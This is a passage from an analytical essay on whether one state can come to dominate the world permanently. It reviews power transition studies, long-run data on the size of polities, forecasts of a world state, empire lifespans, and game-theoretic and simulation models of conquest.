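He found only two wars between a rising power and a dominant one. In 1648 England joined France's war against Spain, and in 1950 China fought the United States in Korea. The number is small in large part because of how he classifies states. He lists no dominant power between 1815 and 1917 and classes Germany as an established great power from 1871, so the 1914 war between Britain and Germany, the standard example of a power transition war, could not have counted.

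His evidence on how great wars begin is more persuasive. Nine wars since 1648 involved most of the great powers, and in six of them the initiator had expected a short, isolated war against a weaker opponent, as Austria did when it attacked Serbia in 1914. Every initiator except Prussia in 1740 lost. Deliberate challenges to the leader are therefore rare, and a state that starts a general war unintentionally has usually ended up weaker.

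### Allison's sixteen cases

Graham Allison popularised a much simpler test. His case file at Harvard's Belfer Center, which he developed in *Destined for War* (2017), lists sixteen occasions since the late fifteenth century when a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one. Twelve ended in war. The exceptions are Spain's rise against Portugal, the American rise against Britain, the Cold War and Germany's rise in Europe since 1990.

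Allison's sample may overrepresent wars, because they are easier to find in the historical record than rivalries that faded away. If he missed eight peaceful cases, including them would lower the share ending in war from 75% to 50%, the same as in *The War Ledger*. Even if he missed none, a sample of sixteen is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 50% to 90%.

The cases also differ widely. Some concern leadership of the world, others only of a region, and in several the rising power never came close to parity. When Japan attacked the United States in 1941, its economy was about a fifth the size of the American one. That war fits Allison's description of a ruling power alarmed by a rising one, but it is poor evidence that parity is dangerous.

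Lynch and Hoffman (2020) surveyed major studies of transitions since 1500 and concluded that the vast majority of transitions involved a direct war between great powers. Because those studies draw on the same few centuries of European and world wars, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. A larger problem is that great powers fought so often before 1815 that almost any relationship between them would have included a war. Lebow notes that they were at war for 95% of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, 71% of the eighteenth and 29% of the years from 1815 to 1914. To show that rising powers are dangerous, Allison would need to compare his cases with pairs of great powers from the same period in which neither was overtaking the other.

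### How the United States passed Britain

The American economy became larger than Britain's in the 1870s, yet most observers did not see the United States as the leading power until the end of the First World War. Britain accepted naval equality in battleships by treaty in 1922. The United States became the clear leader in 1945, some seventy years after its economy overtook Britain's.

Organski attributed the peace to American satisfaction with the British order, an explanation that is easier to give in hindsight than it was at the time. During the Venezuelan border dispute of 1895, Secretary of State Richard Olney told Britain that the United States was practically sovereign in the Americas, and President Cleveland hinted at war. An observer that year could well have classed the United States as dissatisfied.

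Britain had other reasons to give way. It could not easily defend Canada, it bought much of its food from across the Atlantic, and it had more pressing rivals closer to home. The United States wanted primacy in its own hemisphere, which Britain could concede without endangering itself. Germany's fleet was in the North Sea, so a similar concession to Germany would have been far more dangerous. Geography and the presence of other rivals may therefore explain as much as satisfaction does.

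Britain's wars with Germany hastened the transfer, so the case shows only that a leader and its successor can avoid fighting each other. It doesn't show whether leadership would have passed so completely without a war against a third country.

### Nuclear weapons and transitions without a great war

The great powers have not fought a general war since 1945. Many people credit the fear of nuclear retaliation, but Organski and Kugler disagreed. They found that nuclear arsenals had not changed the structure of power in world politics, and that governments in nuclear confrontations did not behave as deterrence theory predicted.

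Power transition theory instead attributes the peace of the Cold War to the Soviet Union's failure to catch up with the United States. *Parity and War* (Kugler and Lemke 1996) even suggested that American leadership, if well conducted, could keep the peace for another century. *The Continuation of History* (Lemke 1997) likewise argued that the end of the Cold War had made a major war much less likely. Both explanations predict peace between 1945 and 1991, so the peace of those years isn't evidence for one over the other.

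The length of the peace since 1945 doesn't settle the question either. Levy's list has ten general wars between 1585 and 1945, or one every 36 years on average. If such wars arrived at random at that rate, there would be about a 10% chance of going 81 years without one. Europe also went 99 years without a general war between the end of the Napoleonic Wars and 1914, before nuclear weapons existed.

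China offers a better test, but it is unfinished. China has passed the United States on Lebow's measure and on the Composite Index of National Capability without war between them, but it is still well behind in naval strength. If China draws level militarily and peace holds, the nuclear explanation will look much stronger, because that is the dangerous period according to power transition theory. Lynch (2025) describes Moscow and Beijing as increasingly confronting the international patterns that the United States and its Western partners prefer, which is at least a sign of dissatisfaction.

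Leadership could still change hands without a great war. A challenger can outgrow the leader, attract the leader's allies and build its own institutions, or the leader can collapse from within. But there would be no peace conference at which the victors rewrite the rules. Gilpin's gap between power and rules could then last for decades, with the old leader holding offices and vetoes that its strength no longer justified. Lebow expects states to compete for standing by means other than conquest, because conquest no longer brings much of it. He cites the fall in America's standing after the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when a survey in 23 countries found a strong preference for Europe to become more influential than the United States.

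Nuclear weapons protect challengers as well as leaders. A leader that sees a nuclear-armed rival catching up can't safely go to war to stop it, and must rely on trade restrictions, alliances or faster growth of its own. A leader may also miss the chance to stop a rival while it is still too weak to defend itself. Duan, in *Power transition in process* (2025), argues that dominant powers have trouble telling which rising state will become the challenger, partly because a rising state has good reason to be accommodating while it is weak.

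## The long record of polities: rise, fall and growing size

The tests of cycles and overtaking cover only about five centuries. Estimates of how much land states and empires controlled go back nearly five thousand years, to the Bronze Age. These estimates are cruder than counts of warships, but they include many more rises and falls, in several regions that had little contact with one another for a long time.

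### Swings and sweeps

The sociologist Christopher Chase-Dunn and his colleagues at the University of California, Riverside, study polities, meaning self-governing units from bands and chiefdoms to empires. They group polities into networks whose members fight and ally with one another. For each network, they plot the territory of whichever polity was largest at each date. If one empire falls and another grows to the same size, the line dips and recovers.

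Chase-Dunn and Inoue (2017), in *Power and Size*, call any upturn in this line an upswing and any downturn a downswing. An upsweep is an upswing that peaks more than a third above the average of the three previous peaks, and a downsweep is a downswing that bottoms out more than a third below the average of the three previous troughs. They count, in five networks, 59 upswings, including 22 upsweeps, and 58 downswings, including 19 downsweeps.

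The next table breaks down the rises, using figures from Inoue, Álvarez and colleagues' *Polity Upsweeps and Collapses Inventory Appendix* (2012). The Central network formed when the Mesopotamian and Egyptian networks merged around 1500 BCE, and it later took in the rest of the world. The last column applies a stricter test, in which a peak must exceed the largest of the previous three by a third.

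| Network | Period | Upswings | Upsweeps | Stricter test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mesopotamia | 2800–1500 BCE | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Egypt | 2850–1500 BCE | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Central | 1500 BCE–1991 CE | 27 | 7 | 5 |
| East Asia | 1300 BCE–1830 CE | 17 | 8 | 5 |
| South Asia | 420 BCE–1008 CE | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | | 59 | 22 | 13 |

Upsweeps make up 37% of the rises, but this overstates how often a rise exceeded the previous record size. If successive peaks alternated forever between 2 and 4 million square kilometres, each peak of 4 million would be 50% above the average of the three before it, so half of all rises would be upsweeps even though peak sizes were not growing over time. Downsweeps are also nearly as common as upsweeps, which suggests that many of both reflect ordinary variation in the size of empires.

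None of those alternating peaks would pass the stricter test, but 13 of the 59 real rises (22%) did. One of the 13, the Eastern Turks in 624, still controlled less land than Han China had. The other 12, about one in five of all the real rises, clearly exceeded every earlier polity in their network. The Mongol empire accounts for two of these because it belonged to both the Central and the East Asian networks.

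The researchers also changed their rules over time. An earlier draft, *Upsweep Inventory* (Álvarez, Inoue and colleagues, 2010), counted 22 upsweeps in 73.5 cycles, or 30%. It counted Rome as an upsweep, although Persia had been as large, because Rome arose in a different part of the network.

### Why the researchers see both a cycle and a trend

Under all these rules, most rises only brought the largest polity back to a size its region had seen before, as we would expect if dominance recurs. But the record size kept increasing. In the Central network, Assyria held 1.4 million square kilometres in 670 BCE, Persia 5.4 million in 480 BCE, the Abbasid caliphate 11.1 million in 750 CE, the Mongols 29.4 million in 1294 and Britain 34.5 million in 1936.

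*Cycles of Rise and Fall, Upsweeps and Collapses*, by Chase-Dunn, Niemeyer and colleagues, borrows an idea from research on cities. Occasionally one city grows far beyond any before it, and others later catch up without growing much larger. The cost of governing at a distance, which Gilpin also described, limits the size of polities. Larger empires therefore needed better transport, communications and administration. If those techniques survive the empire that developed them, its successors can build on them. This would explain why Álvarez and colleagues found few lasting collapses of a whole region.

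South Asia is their main exception to the trend toward larger polities. The Mauryan empire covered 3.7 million square kilometres in 260 BCE, but much smaller states then divided the region for centuries. The correlation between date and the size of the largest polity is only 0.07 in South Asia, compared with 0.72 in the Central network and 0.59 in East Asia.

Chase-Dunn, Inoue and Welch (2017), in *Comparing World-Systems*, report that states from outside the core made about half of the upsweeps in the size of polities and cities. The old leader therefore often fell in the same event that broke the old size limit. These outside states, called "marcher states", may have benefited from not having to defend their rear and from the cohesion that came from living on a hostile frontier. In a network that covers the whole planet, poorer states can still overtake the leader, but no unfamiliar power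 can arrive from beyond the frontier.

### Larger leaders, similar rivals

If the largest polity's rivals grew as well, its growth would not show that dominance accumulates. The political scientist David Wilkinson used histories of battles and diplomacy to rate how unequal power was in each network at regular intervals. His seven categories run from no significant powers to a single empire. Chase-Dunn and Inoue found no long-term trend in these ratings.

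That finding is the most direct evidence against accumulation in the record, but it leaves out the caliphate, the Mongols and every modern leader because Wilkinson had rated the Central network only up to 700 BCE.

The available evidence from the later period fits the same pattern. Persia in 480 BCE had no rival of similar size within its network. Britain in 1936 ruled about six times as much land as Persia had, but it faced the United States, the Soviet Union, Germany and Japan. Chase-Dunn and Zhai (2025), in *The Rise and Decline of U.S. Hegemony In Evolutionary Perspective*, note that single empires sometimes dominated the whole core of earlier systems, whereas several sovereign states have shared the core of the modern one. The United States has been the only superpower since the Soviet collapse, but it has not annexed the other core states.

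Even the record for size has grown slowly in recent centuries. On the figures above, the British Empire exceeded the Mongol Empire by 17%, more than six hundred years later. *U.S. Hegemony In Evolutionary Perspective* (Chase-Dunn and Zhai, 2025) cites newer estimates of 24 million square kilometres for the Mongols and 35.5 million for Britain, which would make the increase 48%. Russia, the largest state today, covers about 17 million.

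Chase-Dunn and colleagues argue that decolonisation has partly hidden the trend. They point instead to the growing size of the leading states, which Arrighi described, and to the spread of international organisations, which Modelski emphasised. Both may well be signs of integration, but counting the gain of colonies and not their loss makes the trend much harder to disprove.

### Forecasts of a world state

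In *Political Expansion As an Expression of the Principle of Competitive Exclusion* (1978), the anthropologist Robert Carneiro argued that larger polities absorb smaller ones, mainly by force. He borrowed the principle from biology, where it means that two species that live in exactly the same way cannot share a territory indefinitely, because one will displace the other. He estimated that the number of independent political units fell from about 600,000 in 1000 BCE to 157 in 1976, and he extended the curve to forecast a single world state around 2300.

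The main objection is that most of this decline came from states absorbing villages and tribes, which is weak evidence about whether one nuclear-armed state could absorb another. The date also depends on the decline continuing to accelerate. If the number of polities fell at the constant rate implied by Carneiro's two figures, it would reach one only around 3800. The number has risen since he wrote, and the United Nations now has 193 members.

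In *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities*, Taagepera dealt with tiny units by calculating an "effective number" of polities, which gives large ones more weight. This number is one divided by the Herfindahl index that Silverberg used for navies. If one state has half the world's people and five others have a tenth each, the effective number is 3.3. Over five thousand years, the effective number fell from almost a million to 24 by area, and from about a thousand to 15 by population. Taagepera extrapolated these trends to a single polity around the year 4000.

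In 2024 he and Miroslav Nemčok published new projections. Taagepera and Nemčok (2024), in *How Top States Have Become Larger*, follow the largest state, while Taagepera and Nemčok (2024), in *How the Number of States Has Decreased, and What Is Ahead*, follow the effective number:

| Trend extended | By area | By population |
|---|---|---|
| Effective number of states | 3700 | 5000 |
| Size of the top state | 4400 | 5300 |

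Their combined date is about 4600. The estimates differ by up to 1,600 years across the two methods and two measures. *More People, Fewer States*, which contains both chapters, warns that the number and size of states have often changed drastically within a single century.

Taagepera finds that the number of polities has fallen, while Wilkinson finds no trend. The two findings are compatible because Taagepera counts polities across the whole world and Wilkinson compares states within one network. When Russia expanded across Siberia, the world's effective number of polities by area fell, though Russia gained much less on its European rivals. States can keep annexing weakly defended land for centuries without any great power absorbing another.

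A trend like Taagepera's also doesn't show whether the world would take the final step to a single state. If one state had 80% of the world's population and another had 20%, the effective number of polities would be about 1.5, but there would still be two sovereign states, and the smaller one might have nuclear weapons.

Raoul Naroll, another anthropologist, had asked in "Imperial Cycles and World Order" (1967) whether the rise and fall of empires was leading to a world state. He saw successive empires reaching further and expected the process to end in unification, some centuries away. The main objection to such arguments is that a record size can only go up. If 27 peaks came in random order, they would include about four new records on average. The Central network's 27 peaks include at least six, and six or more would occur by chance about one time in seven. The sizes of the increases are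 better evidence of growth than the number of records.

Wendt's "Why a World State is Inevitable" (2003) proposes a cause for world unification instead of extrapolating from past trends. Wendt argues that people and groups want others to recognise them as equals, and will fight if they are denied this. As weapons become more destructive, such fights become harder to tolerate. He expects states to respond by accepting common rules, then by defending one another collectively, and finally by giving up their separate right to use force. He guessed that this would take one or two centuries. He thought a world empire built on conquest would not be a stable end point, because its subjects would still lack recognition.

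Vaughn Shannon objected in 2005 that Wendt's argument leaves too little room for people to choose otherwise. Decolonisation is a more concrete problem for the argument, because millions of people after 1945 sought recognition by leaving empires and founding their own states. The desire for recognition, which Wendt expects to unify the world, has therefore recently done much to divide it. Wendt can reply that the world must pass through a stage of equal states before it unifies, but he then needs to explain why those states would merge.

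Expectations of early unification have failed before. In *Introduction to world state futures*, Patomäki recalls that after both world wars, people hoped for a world state in the immediate future.

### Why China reunified and Europe did not

China broke up several times after Qin united it in 221 BCE, but the Sui dynasty reunited it in 589, the Song reunited most of it by 979, and the Mongols conquered all of it by 1279. In western Europe, nobody restored Rome's dominance after the western empire collapsed in the fifth century. Charlemagne, the Habsburgs and Napoleon each built large empires, but none controlled the whole region for long.

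In *War and State Formation in Ancient China and Early Modern Europe* (2005), the political scientist Victoria Tin-bor Hui attributes the different outcomes in China and Europe mainly to how rulers raised armies. From the fourth century BCE, Qin registered its population, conscripted peasants, rewarded success in battle and governed conquered land through appointed officials. Each conquest therefore made it stronger. European kings more often borrowed money, hired mercenaries and sold government offices, so even a successful war could leave them weaker.

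Qin also broke up the alliances against it by bribing ministers, offering separate deals and attacking its rivals one at a time. On this account, neither outcome was inevitable. Better-organised opponents might have stopped Qin, and an early modern European ruler with Qin's methods might have gone much further than Louis XIV did.

Hui's theory explains the first unification well but the later ones less well, because they followed the collapse of states that already had these methods. In *Escape from Rome* (2019), the historian Walter Scheidel compares what happened after these collapses with what happened after Rome's. The rulers who took over northern China kept or rebuilt the system for counting and taxing households, so a successful general could again pay for a large army. In western Europe the Roman tax system decayed, and kings came to depend on landowners who supplied their own soldiers.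 The Church also had its own organisation and could oppose a would-be emperor.

Scheidel also gives geography a large role. The plains of northern China formed a big, populous core near the steppe, and the threat from mounted nomads encouraged large states on both sides of the frontier. Western Europe had several smaller cores separated by mountains and seas, and most of it was far from the steppe. He estimates that Rome ruled about four-fifths of Europe's people at its height, while later powers seldom ruled more than about a fifth.

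Geography cannot be the whole explanation, since Rome united much of the same difficult terrain. Scheidel argues that Rome rose under unusual conditions, with an exceptional ability to mobilise citizens and no equally strong state nearby. That may be right, but it is hard to test an explanation against a single success.

China is an important case for the question of whether dominance accumulates, because it repeatedly unified, collapsed and unified again. A region can therefore return to a single ruler many times without unification becoming permanent.

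In "Testing Balance-of-Power Theory in World History" (2007), William Wohlforth and eight colleagues looked at more regions, using eight case studies that span over two thousand years and range from the Assyrian Near East to Rome, India, China and the Americas. Balancing failed often enough that they rejected the idea of a general tendency towards balance. A companion book from the same year, *The Balance of Power in World History*, found balanced and unbalanced systems to be about equally common.

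States often left resistance to others, or could not tell in time which power was the main threat. Whether a conquest lasted depended heavily on the conqueror's ability to administer it. The cases are few and some are connected, so they cannot give a precise failure rate. But they do show that modern Europe, where coalitions stopped every bid for dominance, is a poor guide to whether rivals will usually succeed. Counter-coalitions may contribute to a leader's fall, but they cannot be relied on to cause it.

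### How long empires last

In "The Life-Spans of Empires" (2011), Samuel Arbesman studied 41 ancient empires and found that they lasted about 220 years on average. He also found that an empire's risk of ending did not seem to depend on its age. If the risk was constant, it was about 0.45% a year, and 63% of empires would survive for a century, 10% for five centuries and 1% for a thousand years.

Marten Scheffer and colleagues reached a different result in "The vulnerability of aging states" (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2023). Across hundreds of premodern states, they found that a state's risk of ending rose steeply for about the first two centuries and then levelled off. They suggested several possible reasons for the rise, including environmental damage, growing inequality and institutions that enrich a small elite.

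If an empire's risk of collapse rose with age, that would support theories in which leading states decay from within, such as Olson's account of interest groups. A constant risk fits better with shocks that can strike at any age, such as invasions or disputed successions. But the average risk can stay constant even when each empire's own risk is rising, because the weaker empires collapse first. Suppose half of all empires have a yearly risk of 1% and half have a risk of 0.25%. After 200 years, most survivors belong to the lower-risk half, and the average risk has dropped from 0.63% to 0.39%, although no empire has become safer. If each empire's risk also rose with age, the two effects could cancel out and produce the constant risk that Arbesman found.

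Small samples cannot distinguish these possibilities well. Patel and colleagues (2025) studied 29 empires. If the lifespans were independent and the risk of ending constant, the margin of error on the average would be roughly 36% either way, so a measured average of 220 years could reflect a true average anywhere from 140 to 300.

Either result would rule out permanent dominance if it held for every future leader. If an empire's risk of falling never drops below some fixed level, the empire will eventually fall. This is true even at a constant 0.01% a year, which would give an average life of 10,000 years. Dominance could last forever only if the risk kept falling fast enough. If it started at Arbesman's 0.45% a year and halved every century, about 40% of empires would never fall. These studies show no such decline in premodern states, but few of those states lasted long enough to reveal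 a very slow one.

Samples that contain only fallen empires have a more basic bias. If ten states were founded at the same time, and nine ended after an average of 150 years while the tenth still existed a thousand years later, a list of completed lifespans would give an average of 150 years and suggest that every state falls. Survival analysis can correct for this by recording the tenth state as having lasted at least a thousand years, but only if the researcher includes that state in the sample.

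It is also hard to decide when an empire ended. Counting from Augustus, Rome lasted about five centuries if it ended with the fall of its western half, or almost fifteen if it ended with the fall of Constantinople in 1453. *More People, Fewer States* uses a simpler measure for 98 major empires, the time each spent above half its maximum size. By that measure, an empire can end while its government is still in power.

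All the empires in these samples had neighbours, as Rome did. Their lifespans are therefore a reasonable guide to how long another empire with rivals would last, but they cannot show how much of the yearly risk of ending would remain for an empire without rivals.

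## Models and simulations: when one power absorbs the rest

Where historical evidence is lacking, we can still use formal models to work out which assumptions lead one power to absorb all its rivals. Some are a line or two of arithmetic about growth, and others are computer simulations in which hundreds of small states conquer one another. In all of them the assumptions largely determine the results, so the models are better for identifying what a takeover depends on than for predicting one.

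### Growth and imitation

In the simplest case, two states grow at different constant rates. (The numbers in this and later worked examples are illustrative and don't come from any study.) Suppose the leader is four times as strong as its rival and grows at 2% a year, while the rival grows at 4%. The rival draws level in about 71 years. Starting eight times as strong would delay this by only another 36 years, so even a very large head start gives little protection against a rival that keeps growing faster.

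With constant growth rates, an actor's strength neither helps nor hinders its growth. In a slightly more general model, each actor's capability x grows according to dx/dt = g·x^p, where g is the same for everyone and p measures how strongly existing capability feeds further growth. An actor's percentage growth rate is g·x^(p−1). When p = 1, this rate is the same for everyone, so the ratio between any two actors' capabilities stays constant. When p is above 1, the rate is higher for stronger actors, as it was for Qin when each conquest brought in more taxpayers and conscripts. When p is below 1, the rate is lower for stronger actors, which is roughly Gilpin's account of rising costs.

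The table tracks the leader's strength as a multiple of the follower's when the leader has a capability of 4, the follower has a capability of 1, and g is 0.02.

| p | Start | After 25 years | After 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| 1 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 1.5 | 4.0 | 9.0 | 36.0 |

In the bottom row the leader's capability would become infinite in year 50. That can't happen, so p has to fall at some point, and the outcome depends on whether it falls before the leader is strong enough to take over. In the top row the ratio shrinks, but this is only partly reassuring for the follower because the absolute gap grows from 3.0 to 3.8. If the outcome of a war depends on how many troops the leader has to spare, the gap may matter more than the ratio.

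Neither model includes imitation. Suppose the leader grows at rate g, and the follower grows only by imitating the leader, closing a fraction d of the remaining gap each year. The leader's strength then settles at 1 + g/d times the follower's. Richard Nelson and Edmund Phelps used an equation of this form in 1966 to describe how ordinary practice catches up with the best available technology. If d is 10%, the leader ends up 1.2 times as strong as the follower when g is 2%, and three times as strong when g is 20%.

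Imitation alone therefore narrows a lead but never reverses it. To overtake, the follower needs an advantage of its own, such as a larger population or better use of what it copies. In the model, a lag in years is also a poor measure of danger. The follower of the slow-growing leader is about nine years behind and the follower of the fast-growing one about six, yet the second is much weaker relative to its leader. The value of d may also change. If the leader stopped all copying, d would fall to zero and the ratio would rise without limit.

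### Why a leader might fight early

A leader that expects a rival to catch up may want to use its advantage while it still has it. But war destroys things the two sides could have shared, so some peaceful division should leave both better off. In "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995), James Fearon asked why states sometimes fail to agree on such a division, and one of his answers was the commitment problem.

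Suppose a leader and a rising rival dispute a territory that yields 100 units this year and 100 next year. If they go to war, each side loses 10 units and the winner keeps everything the territory yields from then on. The leader has an 80% chance of winning this year but only a 30% chance next year.

If the leader fights now, it can expect 150 units (80% of 200, less 10). If it keeps the peace, it can get at most 140. The rival could hand over all 100 units this year, but next year it would give up no more than 40, because it could expect 60 from fighting (70% of 100, less 10). The leader therefore fights, although the war wastes 20 units. Both sides would prefer a deal that gave the leader 155 units and the rival 45, since the rival expects only 30 from a war now. But the rival would have to hand over 55 units next year, and by then it would have no reason to keep its promise.

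The result changes if power shifts less. If its chance of winning fell only to 60%, the leader could count on at least 50 units next year, so peace could bring it 150 in total, as much as war. The result also changes if war is more destructive. If each side lost 60 units by fighting, the leader would expect 100 from attacking now, and the rival could match that by giving up this year's entire yield.

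Robert Powell's "War as a Commitment Problem" (2006) traced several apparently different causes of war to the same mechanism, a large and rapid shift in the distribution of power. One of these causes is bargaining over something that is a source of strength. A state that gives up a fortress to keep the peace will find the next demand harder to refuse, so even a small concession can be too dangerous to make.

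The commitment problem also affects how far the winner goes. If the loser of a limited war can recover, the winner faces the same problem a generation later. The Treaty of Versailles restricted the German army to 100,000 men in 1919, but Germany rearmed in the 1930s, and in the next war the Allies insisted on unconditional surrender. Dan Reiter argued in *How Wars End* (2009) that states are more inclined to fight for total victory when they don't trust an enemy to keep a settlement. Total victory can still stop short of absorption. The Allies occupied Germany, but within ten years West Germany was rearming as a member of NATO. The commitment problem gives a leading state a motive to disarm its rivals or change their governments, but the state needs some further motive to rule them permanently.

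### How repeated chances add up

There have been too few leading powers since 1500 to rule out an occasional takeover, and even a small chance of one adds up over many leaders. Suppose each leading power has a 5% chance of gaining permanent control. The chance that five in a row all fail is 77% (0.95⁵), so Modelski's list would be unsurprising. Over twenty leaders, the chance that at least one succeeds is 64%.

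This calculation depends on the number of leaders, not the number of years. Twenty leaderships would take two thousand years if they lasted a century each, but only two hundred if they lasted a decade each.

The 64% figure depends on each leader having a separate, constant 5% chance of takeover. Suppose instead that takeover is equally likely to be impossible or to have a 10% chance with each leader. The average is still 5%, but the chance that at least one of twenty leaders succeeds drops to 44%, because in half of the cases takeover is impossible. The chance may also shrink over time, for example because states learn to combine earlier against a rising power. If it started at 5% and halved with each new leader, the probability that anyone ever succeeded would be only about 10%. Repeated attempts make a final winner certain only if the chance doesn't shrink this quickly.

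The other assumption is that unification is permanent, which Rome and China give reason to doubt. Suppose a unified world had a 5% chance of breaking up in each period the length of one leadership. In the long run the world would be unified half of the time, so unification would be a phase of a longer cycle rather than an absorbing state.

### Levine and Modica's contest for land

The 5% in these examples is arbitrary. The economists Levine and Modica, in *Conflict, Evolution, Hegemony, and the Power of the State*, instead derive a tendency towards hegemony from the way societies fight. They use "hegemony" to mean one society holding all the land, which scholars of this subject usually call empire. In their model, societies with different institutions compete through conflict, and those with more powerful states have the advantage. When outsiders have little influence, one society tends to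 end up with all the land.

A much simpler toy version shows why. Two states share four provinces, and one province can change hands each year. When each holds two, they are equally likely to gain one. A state that holds three has a 90% chance of taking the fourth and a 10% chance of losing one. A state that holds all four has a 1% chance each year of a revolt that restores its rival with one province.

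One state would hold everything in about 99% of years. Periods of division are short because once one side gets ahead, it will probably win the rest. Only one revolt in twenty leads to the rival taking all four provinces, so each hegemony lasts about 2,000 years on average. But each one eventually falls, and another equally complete one replaces it. This pattern of recurring total dominance resembles China's history more than modern Europe's.

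Now suppose outsiders help the weaker side, so that the state with three provinces wins the fourth only 30% of the time, and the state with all four has a 30% chance each year of losing one. One state would then hold everything in only 37% of years. Britain, behind the English Channel, played a similar part in Europe when it paid for coalitions against Napoleon.

A world state would have no outsiders, so this theory implies that the whole planet should be more prone to hegemony than any region was, unless something else protects the weak. Oceans provide some protection, and nuclear weapons probably provide more. The theory would be easier to test with a measure of outsiders' strength that didn't depend on the outcome. Without one, a defender of the theory could attribute any lasting balance of power to outsiders after the fact.

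Levine and Modica also consider what kind of society comes to dominate. Conflict favours powerful societies, whether or not their people live well. In a simple example, they find that hegemonies set inefficiently high taxes, overpay their officials and leave ordinary people worse off than they need be. Such a hegemony is most likely to be overthrown by what they call a fanatic band, which maximises its power without regard to the incentives that normally keep soldiers and officials loyal. People who fight for a cause can put everything into fighting, at least for a while, because they don't need those rewards. Chase-Dunn's marcher states may have had a similar advantage.

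A later paper, "Survival of the Weakest", allows for three long-run outcomes: an extractive hegemony, a balance among extractive societies, and a balance among more inclusive ones. It considers the last the most favourable to innovation. It traces Europe's inclusive balance to the arrival of the cannon and China's hegemony to Genghis Khan. That is a lot to attribute to two events, and China had already unified several times before the Mongols came.

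### Conquest on a grid

Computer simulations can follow hundreds of states at once and keep track of who borders whom. Stuart Bremer and Michael Mihalka built an early one in 1977, in which states on a grid of hexagons attacked their neighbours and took over those they defeated. Thomas Cusack and Richard Stoll extended it in *Exploring Realpolitik* (1990).

In the simplest models of conquest, the winner takes all of the loser's territory and no province ever breaks away, so the number of states can only fall. A world of 400 states either becomes a single empire after 399 conquests or reaches a standoff in which no state thinks an attack is worth making. A universal empire in such a model is weak evidence about the real world, because the rules don't allow provinces to break away, which is the most common way for empires to shrink.

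Lars-Erik Cederman's *Emergent Actors in World Politics* (1997) produced a more surprising result. David Lazer's 2001 review describes a simulated world on a 20-by-20 grid, in which each square starts as a tiny state. Some states are predators, and the rest try only to keep what they have. Each period, every state receives a random amount of resources for attack and defence. A predator attacks a neighbour if its advantage in total resources is large enough, and conquers it if its advantage along their shared border is also large enough.

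Cederman varied the rules for making decisions and winning battles, and compared how often different outcomes followed. He found that defensive alliances and a military advantage for the defender, which many scholars expect to preserve a balance of power, made it more likely that a single empire would take over.

Suppose ten predators are scattered across the grid. If attacking is easy, several expand at once, and soon four or five large states are blocking one another. If defenders have a strong advantage, most predators never grow beyond a few squares. Eventually one may get lucky and reach 50, and it is then so much larger than each of its neighbours that the defenders' advantage no longer protects them. No rival is large enough to stop it, because the same advantage kept the other predators small.

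Lazer calls the finding fairly compelling after the fact, but he questions whether it holds in a world that already has only a few great powers. This doubt matters because the mechanism depends on strong defences arriving while every state is still small. Nuclear weapons, the strongest defence yet, appeared when several very large states already existed. In Cederman's terms, they may have frozen a late stage of the game, when potential rivals were already large. The argument would apply better to a new arena in which all the competitors were still small.

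Some of the results may also come from technical choices that seem harmless. Cederman's squares produce resources independently of one another, and a state's total is the sum of its squares. As Lazer points out, this makes large states much steadier than small ones. Suppose each square yields 10 units on average with a standard deviation of 3, and a state attacks when it has at least 20% more than its neighbour. Between two single-square states, a given state would have that advantage in about one year in three. Between two states of 100 squares each, it would have it about once in 100,000 years, because high and low yields nearly cancel out within each state. Two large empires would therefore remain at peace almost indefinitely. Most of that stability would disappear if bad years affected whole countries at once, as they can during a drought or under an incompetent government.

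Cederman warned against being too confident that his results were robust. He tried a variant in which large states extract fewer resources per square, a reasonable way to represent the difficulty of governing at a distance. But his squares had no mountains, seas or national loyalties, and Lazer notes that such limits clearly shaped the unification of Germany and Italy.

### What the grids leave out

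Pepinsky (2005), in *From Agents to Outcomes*, raises broader objections to simulations of this kind. Most of these models place states on a flat board with edges, and their designers seldom check whether the board's shape affects the result, though it easily could. On a 20-by-20 board where squares border only those beside, above and below them, a state in the corner has two neighbours and one in the middle has four. A corner state can therefore expand without being attacked from behind, an advantage no state would have on a round planet without natural barriers.

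Many of the models also let states fight only their neighbours. That rules out distant powers that intervene to stop a conqueror, as the United States did twice against Germany. The agents are always whole states, so no interest group or ethnic minority can change what a state does. Pepinsky argues that simulated data can't confirm the theory behind a simulation, because the theory helped produce those data. At most, a run shows that certain rules are enough to generate a certain outcome.

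In *Cycling in the Complexity of Early Societies*, Sergey Gavrilets, David Anderson and Peter Turchin list earlier models, including all three described here, and note that most were run only a few times. If a single empire emerged in seven runs out of ten, for example, the true rate under the same rules could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 93%.

### Secession, terrain and merger

Gavrilets, Anderson and Turchin let polities lose territory as well as gain it. Their agents are villages, which form chains of command under a chief. A polity grows by conquest, but subordinate chiefs can secede and take their villages with them. Polities usually cycle endlessly and irregularly, growing larger and more complex and then quickly collapsing, and no final winner emerges.

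The outcome depends largely on two settings: how reliably the wealthier side wins a conflict, whether between polities or inside one, and how long a chief can expect to stay in power. Large polities last much longer when the wealthier side nearly always wins and when there is an accepted way to choose the next chief. The same world can therefore produce short-lived chiefdoms or durable states even when the competitors' goals stay the same, and the danger of break-up comes largely from inside the polity.

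Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and three colleagues added real geography in "The Fractured-Land Hypothesis" (2023). They divided Eurasia into small cells, each with its actual terrain and agricultural productivity. Each cell starts as an independent state, neighbours fight, and provinces can break away. In their simulations, China tends to unify and Europe tends to stay divided. Mountains and other obstacles are enough to produce this difference on their own, and so is the location of good farmland. This supports Scheidel's emphasis on geography and suggests that results from a featureless board may not transfer to the real map. The model does less well outside Eurasia, and the paper discusses where it departs from the historical record in Africa and the Americas. It is also of little use for understanding an era in which farmland is no longer the main source of power.

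Large states can also form by agreement. Alberto Alesina and Enrico Spolaore modelled the best size for a country in "On the Number and Size of Nations" (1997). A larger population spreads the cost of government over more people, but those people want more varied things from it. Suppose each government costs 1 unit, and the loss from governing dissimilar people is 25 units under a single world state and 25/N units if N equal states divide the world. The total is then 26 units with one state, 10 with five and 12.5 with ten, so five is best. For a single state to be best, the 25-unit loss would have to fall below 2. Cheaper government would instead favour more states.

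They also found that free trade favours smaller countries, which no longer need a large home market, and that democratisation leads to secession. Both findings fit the growth in the number of states since 1945. But the model covers only what people would choose, so it doesn't account for conquest.

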